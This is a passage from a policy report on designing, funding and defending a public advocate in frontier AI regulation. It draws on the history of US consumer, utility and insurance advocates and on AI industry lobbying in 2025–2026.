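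Powell's objections would mostly apply to fundraising appeals inside a chatbot too, because the developer would have to show users a message from its opponent. A neutral notice that a proceeding is open, with a link to the docket, would be legally safer. Powell distinguished TURN's appeals from legal notices, and said states have substantial leeway to require disclosures from businesses. But few people would donate $25 after seeing a notice of a hearing on testing rules. The government could also include the appeals in its own mailings, such as tax notices, since Marshall accepted that a state may use its own resources to subsidize speech.

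Under the ruling, a state can't make a company deliver its opponent's mail, but it can make the company pay for its opponent's lawyers. Powell wrote that a state could charge the company the "reasonable expenses of responsible groups that represent the public interest" in price cases. California was already doing this through intervenor compensation.

Since 1986 the Supreme Court has become more suspicious of laws that make people pay for private groups' speech. But in 2005 it let the government charge cattle producers for beef advertising that some of them disliked, because the government controlled the message. A levy for an advocate inside government fits that decision fairly well, and better than a levy for a private nonprofit would. This is a drawback of chartering the advocate as a nonprofit to protect its head from dismissal.

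### Paying for technical expertise

Thomas estimates that high-quality AI engineers earn roughly $1 million a year. He points out that Congress doesn't write laws that let civil servants earn that much, and uses this to argue for a private self-regulatory organization. A federal advocate would need an exemption from normal pay scales, or would have to hire contractors for much of its expertise.

Texas has had trouble filling posts at far lower salaries. In 2025 its insurance advocate's office had the equivalent of 12.7 full-time staff, out of an authorized 16, and left $218,116 of its general revenue unspent. The office asked for $115,690 over two years to raise the pay of its actuarial, legal and form review staff, and another $61,711 to attract candidates for its vacant deputy post. The Legislative Budget Board recommended neither, though the legislature later gave the office more money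 overall than the board had proposed. The head of the office earns $160,262, about a sixth of Thomas's figure for an engineer.

The advocate may not need six people at $1 million each. A good statistician or security tester could have spotted the problem in the release case. People who can build a frontier model are worth paying for when a dispute depends on how the model works internally. If two of the six earned $1 million and the other four $400,000, the office would save $2.4 million a year. It would still have to manage conflicts of interest from the shares its engineers own and the jobs they may want afterwards.

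State advocates could split the cost of a technical team, with ten states paying $600,000 each for six engineers. The states would have to agree on whose case came first. They might also disagree about what to argue, because a state where a developer has its headquarters may want a lighter rule than its neighbors.

Sharing staff with the regulator is riskier. California's advocate has its own lead attorney but draws other lawyers from the utility commission's legal division and pays for them from its own budget. The statute requires the commission's attorney to fill these requests promptly if the advocate has the money. This gives the advocate access to experienced lawyers, but their division also serves the agency the advocate may want to challenge. The conflict would be worse for engineers, because a CAISI engineer could end up advising the advocate on the quality of a test she helped design.

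An advocate shouldn't borrow employees from developers, as Thomas's self-regulatory organization would, because those employees would return to companies that the office might oppose the following month.

**Outside evaluators.** The advocate could hire a laboratory for a single case, to avoid paying specialists when it doesn't need them. But a laboratory that specializes in frontier models probably depends on developers for access, and often for income. One that earned $5 million a year from developers and $300,000 from the advocate would have an obvious reason to favor developers. The advocate should ask for the laboratory's client list and refuse any laboratory that had recently worked for the developer in the case. That may leave few candidates, so the advocate should also keep some academics on contract.

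In 2025–26, California's advocate may sign expert contracts worth up to $3 million for certain large proceedings, such as mergers, audits and major new transmission lines. The relevant utilities reimburse the cost. An AI statute could likewise make a developer reimburse the advocate's experts when it applies to release a model, so that the office has the money when it needs it. The advocate would have to choose the experts itself, and the developer shouldn't be able to delay payment because it dislikes their findings.

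AI models can do much of the reading. Suppose a developer hands over 10,000 test transcripts. At three minutes each, a person would need 500 hours to read them all. A model could flag the 500 that look most worrying, which staff could read in 25 hours. Staff should also read a random 200 of the rest, which would take another ten hours. If none of those 200 shows a problem, then probably fewer than about 1.5% of the unflagged transcripts do. That could still be more than a hundred transcripts, so this method can find evidence against the developer's model but can't show that it is safe.

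The best models come from the companies the advocate will argue against. A developer could learn about the advocate's case from the questions staff type into its model, and a protective order may forbid staff to upload sealed documents. A model might also be biased toward its maker's products. The office could keep its questions and documents in-house by running an open-weight model on its own computers, although that model may be less capable. To check for bias, staff could give several companies' models the same transcripts with the developer's name removed and compare what each model flags. A person should verify every fact and citation in a filing before the office submits it.

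### A worked budget of $16 million

An advocate with 20 professional staff might cost $16 million a year. The budget below allows $1 million for each of six engineers and $250,000, including benefits, for each of 14 lawyers and analysts. The total comes to $800,000 per position, compared with about $300,000 for utility advocates in California and $122,000 in Texas. Legislators used to those figures will probably find it extravagant.

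It would look tiny as a levy on computing. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it expected to spend about $80 billion that fiscal year on data centers for AI, more than half of it in the United States. Counting only $40 billion, a levy of 0.04%, or 40 cents for every $1,000, would cover the whole $16 million. The rate would be lower still if other companies paid too. (Microsoft's figure is for building data centers, and a levy might instead apply to sales of computing power, which would give a different rate.)

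Thomas wants the statute to set upper and lower limits on his levy as percentages of compute spending. For an advocate, a fixed dollar amount that rises with inflation would be better. At a constant 0.04%, the office would get $48 million if compute spending tripled, even if it had no more proceedings to join than before. If spending halved in an AI slump, the office would lose half its money without anyone deciding to cut its budget. The regulator could still divide the fixed amount among providers according to how much each spends on compute.

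A 50% cut would leave $8 million, less than the $9.5 million the office spends on staff. The office would have to dismiss people even if it stopped all testing, outreach and use of outside experts. The table shows two ways to make the cut.

| Item | Full budget | Equal cuts | Cuts that protect engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | $6 million (6) | $3 million (3) | $4 million (4) |
| Lawyers and analysts | $3.5 million (14) | $1.75 million (7) | $2 million (8) |
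| Outside experts | $2 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Testing and compute | $3 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Outreach | $1.5 million | $0.75 million | None |
| Total | $16 million | $8 million | $8 million |

Suppose each release case takes two engineers four months, so that one can check the other's work. The full office has six engineers and can handle nine cases a year. If its budget is halved and the cuts are spread equally, it keeps three engineers, who form only one pair and can handle three cases a year. The office then loses two thirds of its casework, and a developer that files its application while the pair is busy may face no technical opposition.

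If the office protects its engineers, it keeps two pairs and six cases a year but loses the surveys and citizen panels it uses to learn what its constituents want. It would then hear mostly from groups with the money to contact it, as the second rail advocate did. It would also have only $500,000 for outside experts, who may be the only people able to test a claim about biology or hacking.

The law can soften a sudden budget cut by letting the office keep unspent money. Texas's insurance advocate asked to carry money from the first year of the state's two-year budget into the second because vacancies had left it with funds it couldn't use in time. The Legislative Budget Board supported the request. An AI advocate with an $8 million reserve could run at full strength for a year after a 50% cut, long enough to finish its open cases and ask the legislature to reconsider. The statute would have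 to bar the legislature from taking the reserve in an ordinary budget bill, though a later law could still repeal the ban.

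## Why legislatures reject or abolish public advocates

Congress spent 17 years considering whether to create an advocate to represent consumers before the entire federal government. At least one chamber passed a bill to create it in each of four successive Congresses, but none of the bills became law.

### A consumer advocate for the whole government

In 1961 Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a bill to create a Department of Consumers, and Representative Benjamin Rosenthal proposed a similar department in 1965. Under Senator Gaylord Nelson's version, which had hearings in 1969, the department would also have taken over some regulatory work from other agencies. Most witnesses opposed the bill, according to *Independent Consumer Agency* (1977), a chapter in a Senate committee's study of regulation. James Goddard, who had run the Food and Drug Administration, warned that the department would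 simply absorb ineffective programs and their uncommitted staff.

Another plan would have put a consumer office close to the president, but consumer groups objected that it would depend on how much each administration cared. In 1970 a Senate committee chose an independent agency that would argue for consumers before other agencies and in federal court but have no power to regulate. Those terms made it a public advocate, although one with an enormous constituency and the right to appear before almost any federal agency.

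These were the votes on passing the bill:

| Year | House | Senate | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | No vote | 74–4 | The House Rules Committee |
| 1971–72 | 344–44 | No vote | A filibuster |
| 1974 | 293–94 | No vote | A filibuster |
| 1975 | 208–199 | 61–28 | President Ford's veto threat |
| 1978 | 189–227 | No vote | The House |

In a filibuster, senators prolong debate to prevent a vote. Until 1975, stopping one took two thirds of the senators voting. The U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions* lists three failed attempts in 1972, two of which fell three votes short. Supporters tried four more times in 1974, and the last attempt, at 64 to 34, fell two votes short, according to the U.S. Senate's list for that Congress. Six months later, the Senate lowered the threshold to 60 votes, so 64 would have been enough.

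House support for the bill fell with each vote, from 89% of those voting in 1971 to 76%, then 51% in 1975 and finally 45%. Members risked little by voting yes while they expected a filibuster or a veto to stop the bill. That may explain some of the losses after Jimmy Carter, who had promised to sign it, became president, but it can't explain the narrow vote in 1975, when Gerald Ford had already said he would veto it.

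### What opponents argued

*Is It Time for Another Round of Consumer Protection?*, by the historian Lizabeth Cohen (2010), groups the business case against the agency into three arguments: competition already protected consumers, because they could take their money elsewhere; the agency would add bureaucracy to a government that regulated too much; and businesses would have to pass the costs on in higher prices. Ronald Reagan, by then a former governor, said the agency's supporters thought people were "too dumb to buy a box of corn flakes without being cheated."

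The National Association of Manufacturers and the American Petroleum Institute objected at congressional hearings that the agency would promote consumers' interests at the expense of the public interest as a whole. As the Senate study pointed out, they were confusing an advocate with a judge, because the regulators would still have weighed everyone's interests and made the decisions.

Critics also worried about "dual prosecutors," meaning that a company already facing a penalty from one agency could have a second government lawyer arguing against it. The Senate study replied that most proceedings concern prices, licenses or standards, and that enforcement cases sometimes set policy that affects consumers. The worry was still reasonable, but sponsors could have addressed much of it by keeping the advocate out of decisions about individual penalties.

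Opponents also objected that the agency would delay decisions. Ford's attorney general, Edward Levi, said that a decision that should take a week might take one to three months. The Heritage Foundation's *Consumer Protection Act* (1977) reported fears that the agency would slow the licensing of nuclear plants while parts of the country were short of fuel. An advocate does slow decisions, and the delay can hurt even the people it represents.

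The best objection came from the US Chamber of Commerce, which pointed out that consumers disagree. Some want safer products and others want cheaper ones, so the agency would have had to decide what was best for 210 million people. The Senate study called this "probably the thorniest problem" and replied that consumers with other views could still present them. But those who couldn't afford a lawyer would have had no representative, and a federal agency would have been arguing against them. State utility advocates have much less of this problem because nearly all their constituents want lower bills.

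### The defeat in 1978

In early 1977 both sides expected the bill to pass. *A Carter Issue Turns on Him* (Johnson, 1978) reports that one trade association's Washington representative privately told clients to prepare to live with the agency. A House committee approved the bill that May, but only by 22 votes to 21.

The sponsors had already conceded a great deal and conceded more before the final vote. According to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress*, the last version would have closed the agency after five years. The government would first have had to find at least $11 million worth of existing consumer work to move into the agency, so most of the agency's $15 million budget would have paid for things the government was already doing. The agency would also have had to stay out of Agriculture Department proceedings on imports and exports. The 1977 version exempted labor disputes, although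 strikes can raise prices. Sponsors also changed the agency's name after certified public accountants complained about the initials CPA.

Some of these concessions won votes. The Heritage Foundation reported that observers credited the five-year limit with getting the bill through the House committee. A later compromise gained 14 supporters, according to *Why the House Voted Down The Consumer Bill* (Green, 1978), an account by a campaigner for the agency. But no concession could satisfy members who opposed creating another agency. Voteview records that Representative Dan Glickman proposed a consumer counsel in each of 23 federal departments instead, but the final bill kept the single agency.

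Meanwhile the opposition had grown. The Chamber of Commerce and the manufacturers' association worked with the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives founded in 1972. By 1978 a special working group against the bill had more than 400 corporate and trade association members. *Lobbying America* (2014), by the historian Benjamin Waterhouse, explains that business was unusually united because companies of every kind had to pay for the new consumer and environmental rules, whereas earlier regulation had often helped one company or industry at another's expense. More than 100 companies, led by the retailer Montgomery Ward, did support the agency, but they had no comparable organization.

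Opponents worked to make the agency look unpopular. The Business Roundtable hired a firm that sent ready-made editorials and cartoons to 3,800 newspapers without disclosing that a business lobby was behind them. Newspapers printed them about 2,000 times, by the firm's own count. The Chamber of Commerce publicized a poll in which 81% of Americans opposed the agency, but the question described it as "an additional consumer protection agency on top of all the other agencies." The Library of Congress called the poll biased. A Louis Harris survey found 55% in favor and 28% against.

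Supporters answered with the "nickel campaign," in which people sent nickels to Congress to show how little the agency would cost each of them. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Consumers Rain Nickels on Congress*, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader led a 95-member coalition of consumer, labor, farm and business interests that hoped Congress would pass the bill in the fall of 1977.

The House was due to vote on the bill in November 1977. Esther Peterson, the White House consumer adviser, wanted to go ahead, but House leaders expected to lose and postponed the vote until February. Green names ten members who had said they would vote yes in November but didn't in February. Even with all ten votes, the bill would have lost 199 to 217. However, some members voted no only after they saw that the bill was failing. On the morning of the February vote, business lobbyists estimated that they led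 by eight votes. If they were right, the ten could have changed the result.

### Why it lost

Historians mostly agree on the causes but differ in emphasis. Cohen stresses the scale of the business campaign and concludes that supporters needed to control the message instead of relying on the bill's merits. Lawrence Glickman, in *Consumer Protection Redux*, gives even more weight to language. He describes how opponents used phrases such as "monster superagency" and "super snoops" to turn a modest office into a symbol of everything people disliked about liberal government.

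The comparison with existing regulators was particularly effective. Members heard that the agency would be another OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, which many businesses hated. OSHA had $136 million a year and could order employers to change their workplaces, while the new agency would have had about a ninth of that budget and no power to issue orders. But explaining the difference took time, and one member told supporters he didn't want to do it "500 times in my district."

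Consumer campaigners put more of the blame on money. Ralph Nader, in *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat*, argued that members depended too heavily on business donors to offend them. In 1977, corporate political committees gave congressional candidates more than labor unions did for the first time, but the gap, $937,000 to $844,000, was too small to explain much by itself. These figures leave out donations from individual executives, which came to millions of dollars.

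Fear of losing an election fits the individual cases better. Charles Bennett, a Florida Democrat, had voted for stronger versions in 1971, 1974 and 1975. He told Nader that he still liked the bill but didn't want the Chamber of Commerce's allies to challenge him in a primary, and he voted no. Tom Foley, an influential Washington state Democrat, turned against the bill three days after a strong conservative won a special election near Seattle. Members could reasonably expect business owners in their districts to remember a yes vote, while most of the people who told Harris they wanted the agency would never know how their representative had voted.

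Some members said Nader's pressure had put them off. Green thinks this was an excuse. The pressure can't have been the main cause, because support had been falling for years.

### Other advocates that failed or lost their independence

Congress came closer to creating an advocate for energy customers in 2009. Stein notes that the House's climate bill that year included an Office of Consumer Advocacy at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas. The bill narrowly passed the House, but the Senate never voted on it. The dispute was about limiting greenhouse gas emissions, so the outcome is little evidence of what legislators thought of the advocate. But an advocate attached to a much larger bill can fail because of opposition to the rest of the bill. Creating an AI advocate by amending the FRONTIER Act would carry the same risk, though a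 separate bill might never get a vote.

Mississippi's House passed a bill to create a utility advocate in 2009, but the Senate didn't, and the state still had no advocate when Stein wrote in 2012. Because Mississippi elects its utility commissioners, an opponent can argue that voters already choose the people who protect them. But even an elected commissioner has to balance interests, and Holburn and Vanden Bergh found that states with elected commissioners were about as likely as others to create an advocate.

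Legislatures can also weaken an advocate by merging it into a larger department. New York gave its consumer office power to represent utility customers in 1970, before any other state in Holburn and Vanden Bergh's study. In 2011 the state merged that office, the Consumer Protection Board, into its Department of State, which still has a unit that argues for customers in utility cases. A merger is easier to defend than abolition because the work continues, but the office then has to compete for attention with the department's many other duties.

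New Jersey went further in 2010 and abolished its Department of the Public Advocate, which had represented the public on a wide range of issues. Its utility division survived as a separate office. In both states, the work that had a clear constituency and regular proceedings outlasted the broader agency. Congress, by contrast, let its airline and rail advocates disappear completely.

### The office that Texas kept

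Texas periodically reviews its agencies to decide whether they should continue. In 2008 the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission, which carries out these reviews, recommended abolishing the Office of Public Insurance Counsel. The office argues for consumers before the state's insurance regulator, the Department of Insurance. The staff wanted to replace it with a consumer representative inside the department, reasoning that this person could bring consumers' views into all the department's work.

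Claims Journal reports that several insurers' associations supported the proposal. The head of the office, Rod Bordelon, and the insurance commissioner, Mike Geeslin, opposed it. Geeslin told the commission that his department strongly favored keeping the office separate. His opposition was more telling than Bordelon's because he ran the agency that the office criticized. The change would also have put him in the awkward position of being responsible for both insurance decisions and the person objecting to them.

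The commission kept the office separate and proposed reviewing it again in 12 years. The commission's vice chair, Republican state senator Glenn Hegar, made the proposal while Republicans controlled the state's government. The office therefore had defenders outside the party that usually creates consumer advocates.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that favors free markets, wanted to abolish the office without replacing it. In testimony to the state, it argued that the whole system of checking insurance prices and policies before sale did more harm than good, because waiting for approval discouraged new products and price competition (Texas Public Policy Foundation, 2009). Reviews of advertisements alone took an average of 23.8 days. The foundation wanted the state to act on complaints and punish illegal behavior after it occurred instead.

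The foundation estimated that abolishing the office would save $1.044 million a year and eliminate 16.5 jobs. It thought lighter regulation would save much more, and claimed that state control of policy wording had cost Texans more than $899 million in extra premiums between 2001 and 2005, when claims for mold damage rose sharply. But it didn't show how much of that cost, if any, resulted from the advocate's work, so the figure is mainly an argument against the regulation.

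The foundation's reasoning is sound but incomplete. If the state stopped reviewing prices and policies in advance, most of the advocate's proceedings would disappear. Insurance customers can also change companies, which most electricity customers can't, so they need less help with prices. But competition works badly when customers can't judge what they are buying, and few people read an insurance policy closely before they make a claim. It does even less for people who aren't customers. Somebody harmed by a stranger's misuse of an AI model can't avoid that harm by switching chatbots.

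### When states create advocates

Holburn and Vanden Bergh studied why some states created utility advocates and others didn't. Of the 46 states they followed from 1970 to 1995, 31 passed laws creating one. States where Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers were about four times as likely to pass such a law in a given year.

Among those states, the ones with the least secure governments were the most likely to create an advocate. The researchers scored security over the previous six years by multiplying the share of that time the governor's party had held the governorship by the majority party's average share of legislative seats. If the governor's party had been in office for three of the six years and the majority had averaged 60% of the seats, the score was 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. A Democratic government's estimated chance of creating an advocate in a given year was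 20% with the lowest possible score and below 1% with the highest.

Holburn and Vanden Bergh explain this as a way to lock in a policy. A government that expects to stay in power can pressure the utility commission directly, through hearings and budgets, and change its demands as circumstances change. A permanent advocate would take away some of that flexibility. A government that expects to lose the next election has little use for that flexibility. If it creates an advocate by law, its opponents will have to win a vote to repeal the law, and the office and the people it represents will have a reason to fight the repeal. When they wrote, Holburn and Vanden Bergh knew of no state that had repealed such a law.

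Another possible explanation is that new governments simply pass more laws, including ones their opponents had blocked for years. Such a government gets a low score because its party has held the governorship for so little time. When the researchers used later election results instead of the past record, they found no clear effect. That doesn't refute the theory, because politicians can't foresee those results, but it leaves the other explanation open.

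The best evidence for locking in is that insecurity mattered only for advocates limited to households and small businesses. It made no clear difference for offices that also represented industrial customers. The theory predicts this because industrial customers can lobby any government that comes to power. However, only 15 states created the narrower kind of office.

Congress didn't follow this pattern in 1978. The Democrats had recently won back the presidency after eight years, so the party had good reason to lock in its policies. But individual members were worried about their own seats, and voting no was the safest way to protect them. A party may benefit from creating an advocate even if many of its members would rather not vote for one.

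### Which causes the cases support

Concentrated opposition clearly matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Utilities are about as concentrated as opponents can be, and 45 states have created advocates anyway. The federal agency's main disadvantage was that it threatened nearly every industry. A utility advocate threatens a few companies, and other businesses may want one because they buy electricity too. Holburn and Vanden Bergh estimate that a typical increase in industry's share of a state's electricity use raised the yearly chance of creating an advocate from 2.6% to 7.4%. Most of the offices created represented industrial customers as well as households.

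Weak organization among supporters is another major reason legislatures reject public advocates. Polls showed two-to-one support for the consumer agency, but few voters would have punished a legislator for opposing it. State advocates were easier to establish because people saw the problem on their electricity bills. The oil price rise of 1974 made a state about two and a half times as likely to create an advocate that year. Supporters of an AI advocate may do best after a widely felt harm, if they already have a bill ready.

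There is much less evidence that regulators block advocates, and in Texas the regulator helped save the state's advocate. States whose utility commissions had more staff relative to their population were less likely to create an advocate, and Holburn and Vanden Bergh suggest that well-funded commissions may have lobbied against the idea. But the statistical result is weak, and legislators may just have thought that a well-staffed commission needed less help.

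Fear of bureaucracy hurt the proposed agency in 1978. Explaining his vote against it, Nick Rahall's office (1978) quoted the West Virginia Democrat as saying that government should be "made better, not bigger." Business groups encouraged this fear but didn't create it. Carter had campaigned for president against bloated government, which made it awkward for him to ask for a new agency a year later.

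Direct cost was a comparatively minor reason. The federal government spent about $459 billion in 1978, so the agency's $15 million would have been about three cents of every $1,000 it spent. Cost is a more persuasive reason when a state is short of money, as New York and New Jersey were when they reorganized their offices. Even then, closing a small office saves little, and a levy on industry would relieve taxpayers of most of the cost.

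Opponents also repeatedly claim that the regulator already serves the public. Ford wanted to improve existing agencies instead of adding one. *The Washington Post*, which had previously supported the consumer agency, opposed it on the day the voting began, partly because Carter had appointed so many officials who sided with consumers. But those officials served only as long as the administration did. By 1982 Reagan's consumer affairs director was saying that competition would protect consumers if businesses regulated themselves. An advocate created in 1978 could have argued against that view before every agency that adopted it. Its sponsors had accepted a five-year limit, though, so it would have needed Reagan's signature to continue beyond about 1983.

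## How AI industry opposition affects the design

As of early December 2026, no AI company or trade association appears to have taken a public position on a public advocate, whereas the businesses that defeated the federal consumer agency in 1978 explained at length what they disliked about it. A designer therefore has to guess at the AI industry's objections from its positions on similar powers, such as outside access to test results and the government's power to block a model.

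### What companies think of similar powers

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, describes the federal law the company wants. The developer obligations it proposes would give independent evaluators much of the access a public advocate needs, though they don't involve an advocate. An evaluator could read a developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and ask about its safeguards. The evaluator could also publish criticism, as long as it left out confidential details.

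Anthropic is more wary of what the government might do with the results. The options it proposes for limiting the responsible agency include making the agency go to court before imposing a remedy and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. A developer could challenge a remedy through a fast court process, but the framework gives nobody a matching right to challenge a decision not to act. Anthropic would probably object less to an advocate that reads documents than to one that can appeal. Even that is uncertain, because an evaluator, unlike an advocate, doesn't argue for anyone, and the developer usually chooses it.

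OpenAI's June blueprint would give outsiders less. Khan points out that developers would decide what to redact from their own reports, and that the yearly audit wouldn't check those redactions. The blueprint also limits "safety" to catastrophic risks, which leaves out fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. A law with that scope would give an advocate no forum to speak for many of the people the advocate might be created to represent.

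Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by AI investors and executives, is likely to be more hostile. In December 2025 it ran a television ad against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the ad accused him of empowering "dysfunctional bureaucrats" who would crush innovation and cost the state jobs. Bores's bill mainly required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A group that attacked those requirements as bureaucracy is unlikely to support a new government office with its own lawyers.

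### How companies influence AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, before any of the American frontier AI laws discussed here existed. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and campaign groups, but nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts said companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, such as by steering officials toward some risks and away from others. Experts also mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and company control over the information officials saw in 9.

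Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about large companies using strict rules to shut out rivals, a concern raised in only three interviews. Wei and colleagues list public advocates among the possible safeguards, an idea they took from earlier research on capture rather than from the interviews.

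One expert said companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. This supports giving an advocate engineers and test results, since lawyers alone would be at a disadvantage in those disputes. The study also identifies the period before anyone has drafted a proposal as potentially the most important time to widen access, and an advocate that could only comment on finished drafts would miss it.

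In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) defined 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Most of these mechanisms operate outside regulatory proceedings. Companies sponsor research, run publicity campaigns, hire former officials and sometimes ignore existing law. An advocate could do little about these, but it could do more about companies that play down risks to a regulator or help write the regulator's rules.

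The counts don't measure how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues don't claim they do. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles the researchers collected themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. Labeling the articles also took a lot of judgment. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The list is most useful as a reminder that industry would keep most of its channels of influence even if the advocate were very good.

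### Lobbying, elections and state laws

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). It was also funding candidates who wanted stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, a group that supports more oversight. Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

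Meta started its own political committee, partly to counter state regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The company put $65 million into politics and later withdrew $25 million, according to a report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

The two main networks took opposite sides in Bores's 2026 run for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost the June primary. In November, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First had backed won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48 (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). Leading the Future's record looks better than it was because many of its candidates ran in safe seats.

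The election went badly for the industry's allies. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. That helps supporters of regulation in general, but these voters weren't asking for a public advocate. As in 1978, a legislator could vote against one without many people noticing.

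The industry and its allies have also tried to remove state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft bill that article describes, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors.

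The companies disagree about what should replace state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to copy the main state safety laws and then override them. Anthropic supported the California, New York and Illinois laws and wrote in June that Congress should override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the company's own framework. Supporters of a public advocate therefore don't face a unified industry, though companies that disagree about testing could still join in opposing an office that might sue any of them.

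### The bill Anthropic circulated in October

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models, and developers could pay the evaluators. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports a threshold for deaths and damage that is nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act's. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

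An advocate would have had very little to do under this bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but noted that it contained almost no rulemaking, while the FRONTIER Act has a great deal. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected that the court procedure would require the judge to consider how a suspension would harm the developer but would not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints both comments. If Congress used such a procedure, it should let an advocate appear in court and present evidence of the harm from leaving the model in use.

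Others thought the bill went too far. David Sacks, who used to oversee AI policy at the White House, said its definition of a frontier system could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied two days after the leak that the company would rewrite the section on state laws so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the damage threshold. But he defended requiring a court order, because the power to halt a model is substantial and a government could abuse it.

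That fear has some basis. The export controls of June 2026 took Anthropic's best models off the market for almost three weeks, and a legal technology company sued over the decision (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An advocate for users might have argued for restoring access. Supporters' most persuasive argument to a nervous developer may be that an office representing users will sometimes seek the same outcome as the company, and that a judge may find it more credible than the company's own lawyers.

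### Objections on the merits

A good objection doesn't become a bad one because a company with money at stake makes it. Five deserve an answer.

An advocate could delay useful products in a field where a model may be out of date within months. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers already update their models almost weekly, so a right to contest every update would be unworkable. The advocate should be able to contest general rules, auditors' licenses and major releases, but not routine updates. It should also be bound by the same deadlines as everyone else. If the regulator has 120 days to decide, an advocate that files on day 63 adds no time to the proceeding. An appeal can add months, but only if a court suspends the decision. Some harmful delay will remain, so a legislature that can't accept any shouldn't create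 the office.

Critics could also say that the office would duplicate work, since CAISI, independent evaluators and state attorneys general already watch developers. They would be partly right about testing. If an evaluator has already run 10,000 biology tests, the advocate should get the full report instead of paying to repeat them, and spend its money on questions the evaluator didn't ask. But the advocate would also do work that the evaluator wouldn't, such as telling the regulator what the results mean for a particular group and appealing if the regulator ignores them.

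Leaks are a more serious problem. Suppose each person who can read a dangerous test file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it each year. Ten readers at the advocate's office would add about a 1% annual chance of a leak, which is high if the file explains how to make a virus. The secure rooms and sealed filings described earlier reduce this risk but can't eliminate it, so only two or three people should see the most dangerous material.

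AI companies share some safety information with one another through a private body, the Frontier Model Forum, and Ball adds that they need to know a regulator won't use it against them. An advocate's job includes using companies' information against them, so developers might share less if they expected an advocate to read everything they shared, and everyone would be worse off. The law should therefore give the advocate access to whatever companies must submit in a case, but not to information they exchange voluntarily.

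Companies will probably complain about litigation too. But developers will be able to sue whether or not an advocate exists, and letting only one side appeal affects even decisions that never reach a court. Suppose an official can't decide between a strict testing rule and a lenient one. If only developers can appeal, the strict rule may keep her agency in court for a year and the lenient one won't, so she has an obvious reason to choose the lenient one. If the advocate can appeal too, either rule could lead to a lawsuit, so she has more reason to choose the one that the evidence supports. The law can limit the burden of litigation by allowing one appeal per decision and setting a short deadline for filing it.

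Ball objects to a central AI regulator mainly because it would create a "chokepoint." AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, health care providers and media companies, all of whom have powerful lobbies. Any of these groups could press a single agency for rules that slow AI down or make it less useful, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check the AI's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle these conflicts openly.

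He was writing about regulators, but a badly designed advocate would make the problem worse. If its mandate covered every worker displaced by AI, a lawyers' association could ask a publicly funded office to help it fight off cheaper competition. If the mandate covered only people who have no paid representative, the office could defend that competition instead. For example, the association might want a lawyer to check every will that an AI drafts, which would raise the price from $20 to $200. The association would lobby the regulator with or without the advocate's help. Most people who would buy the $20 version wouldn't lobby, so the advocate could argue for them.

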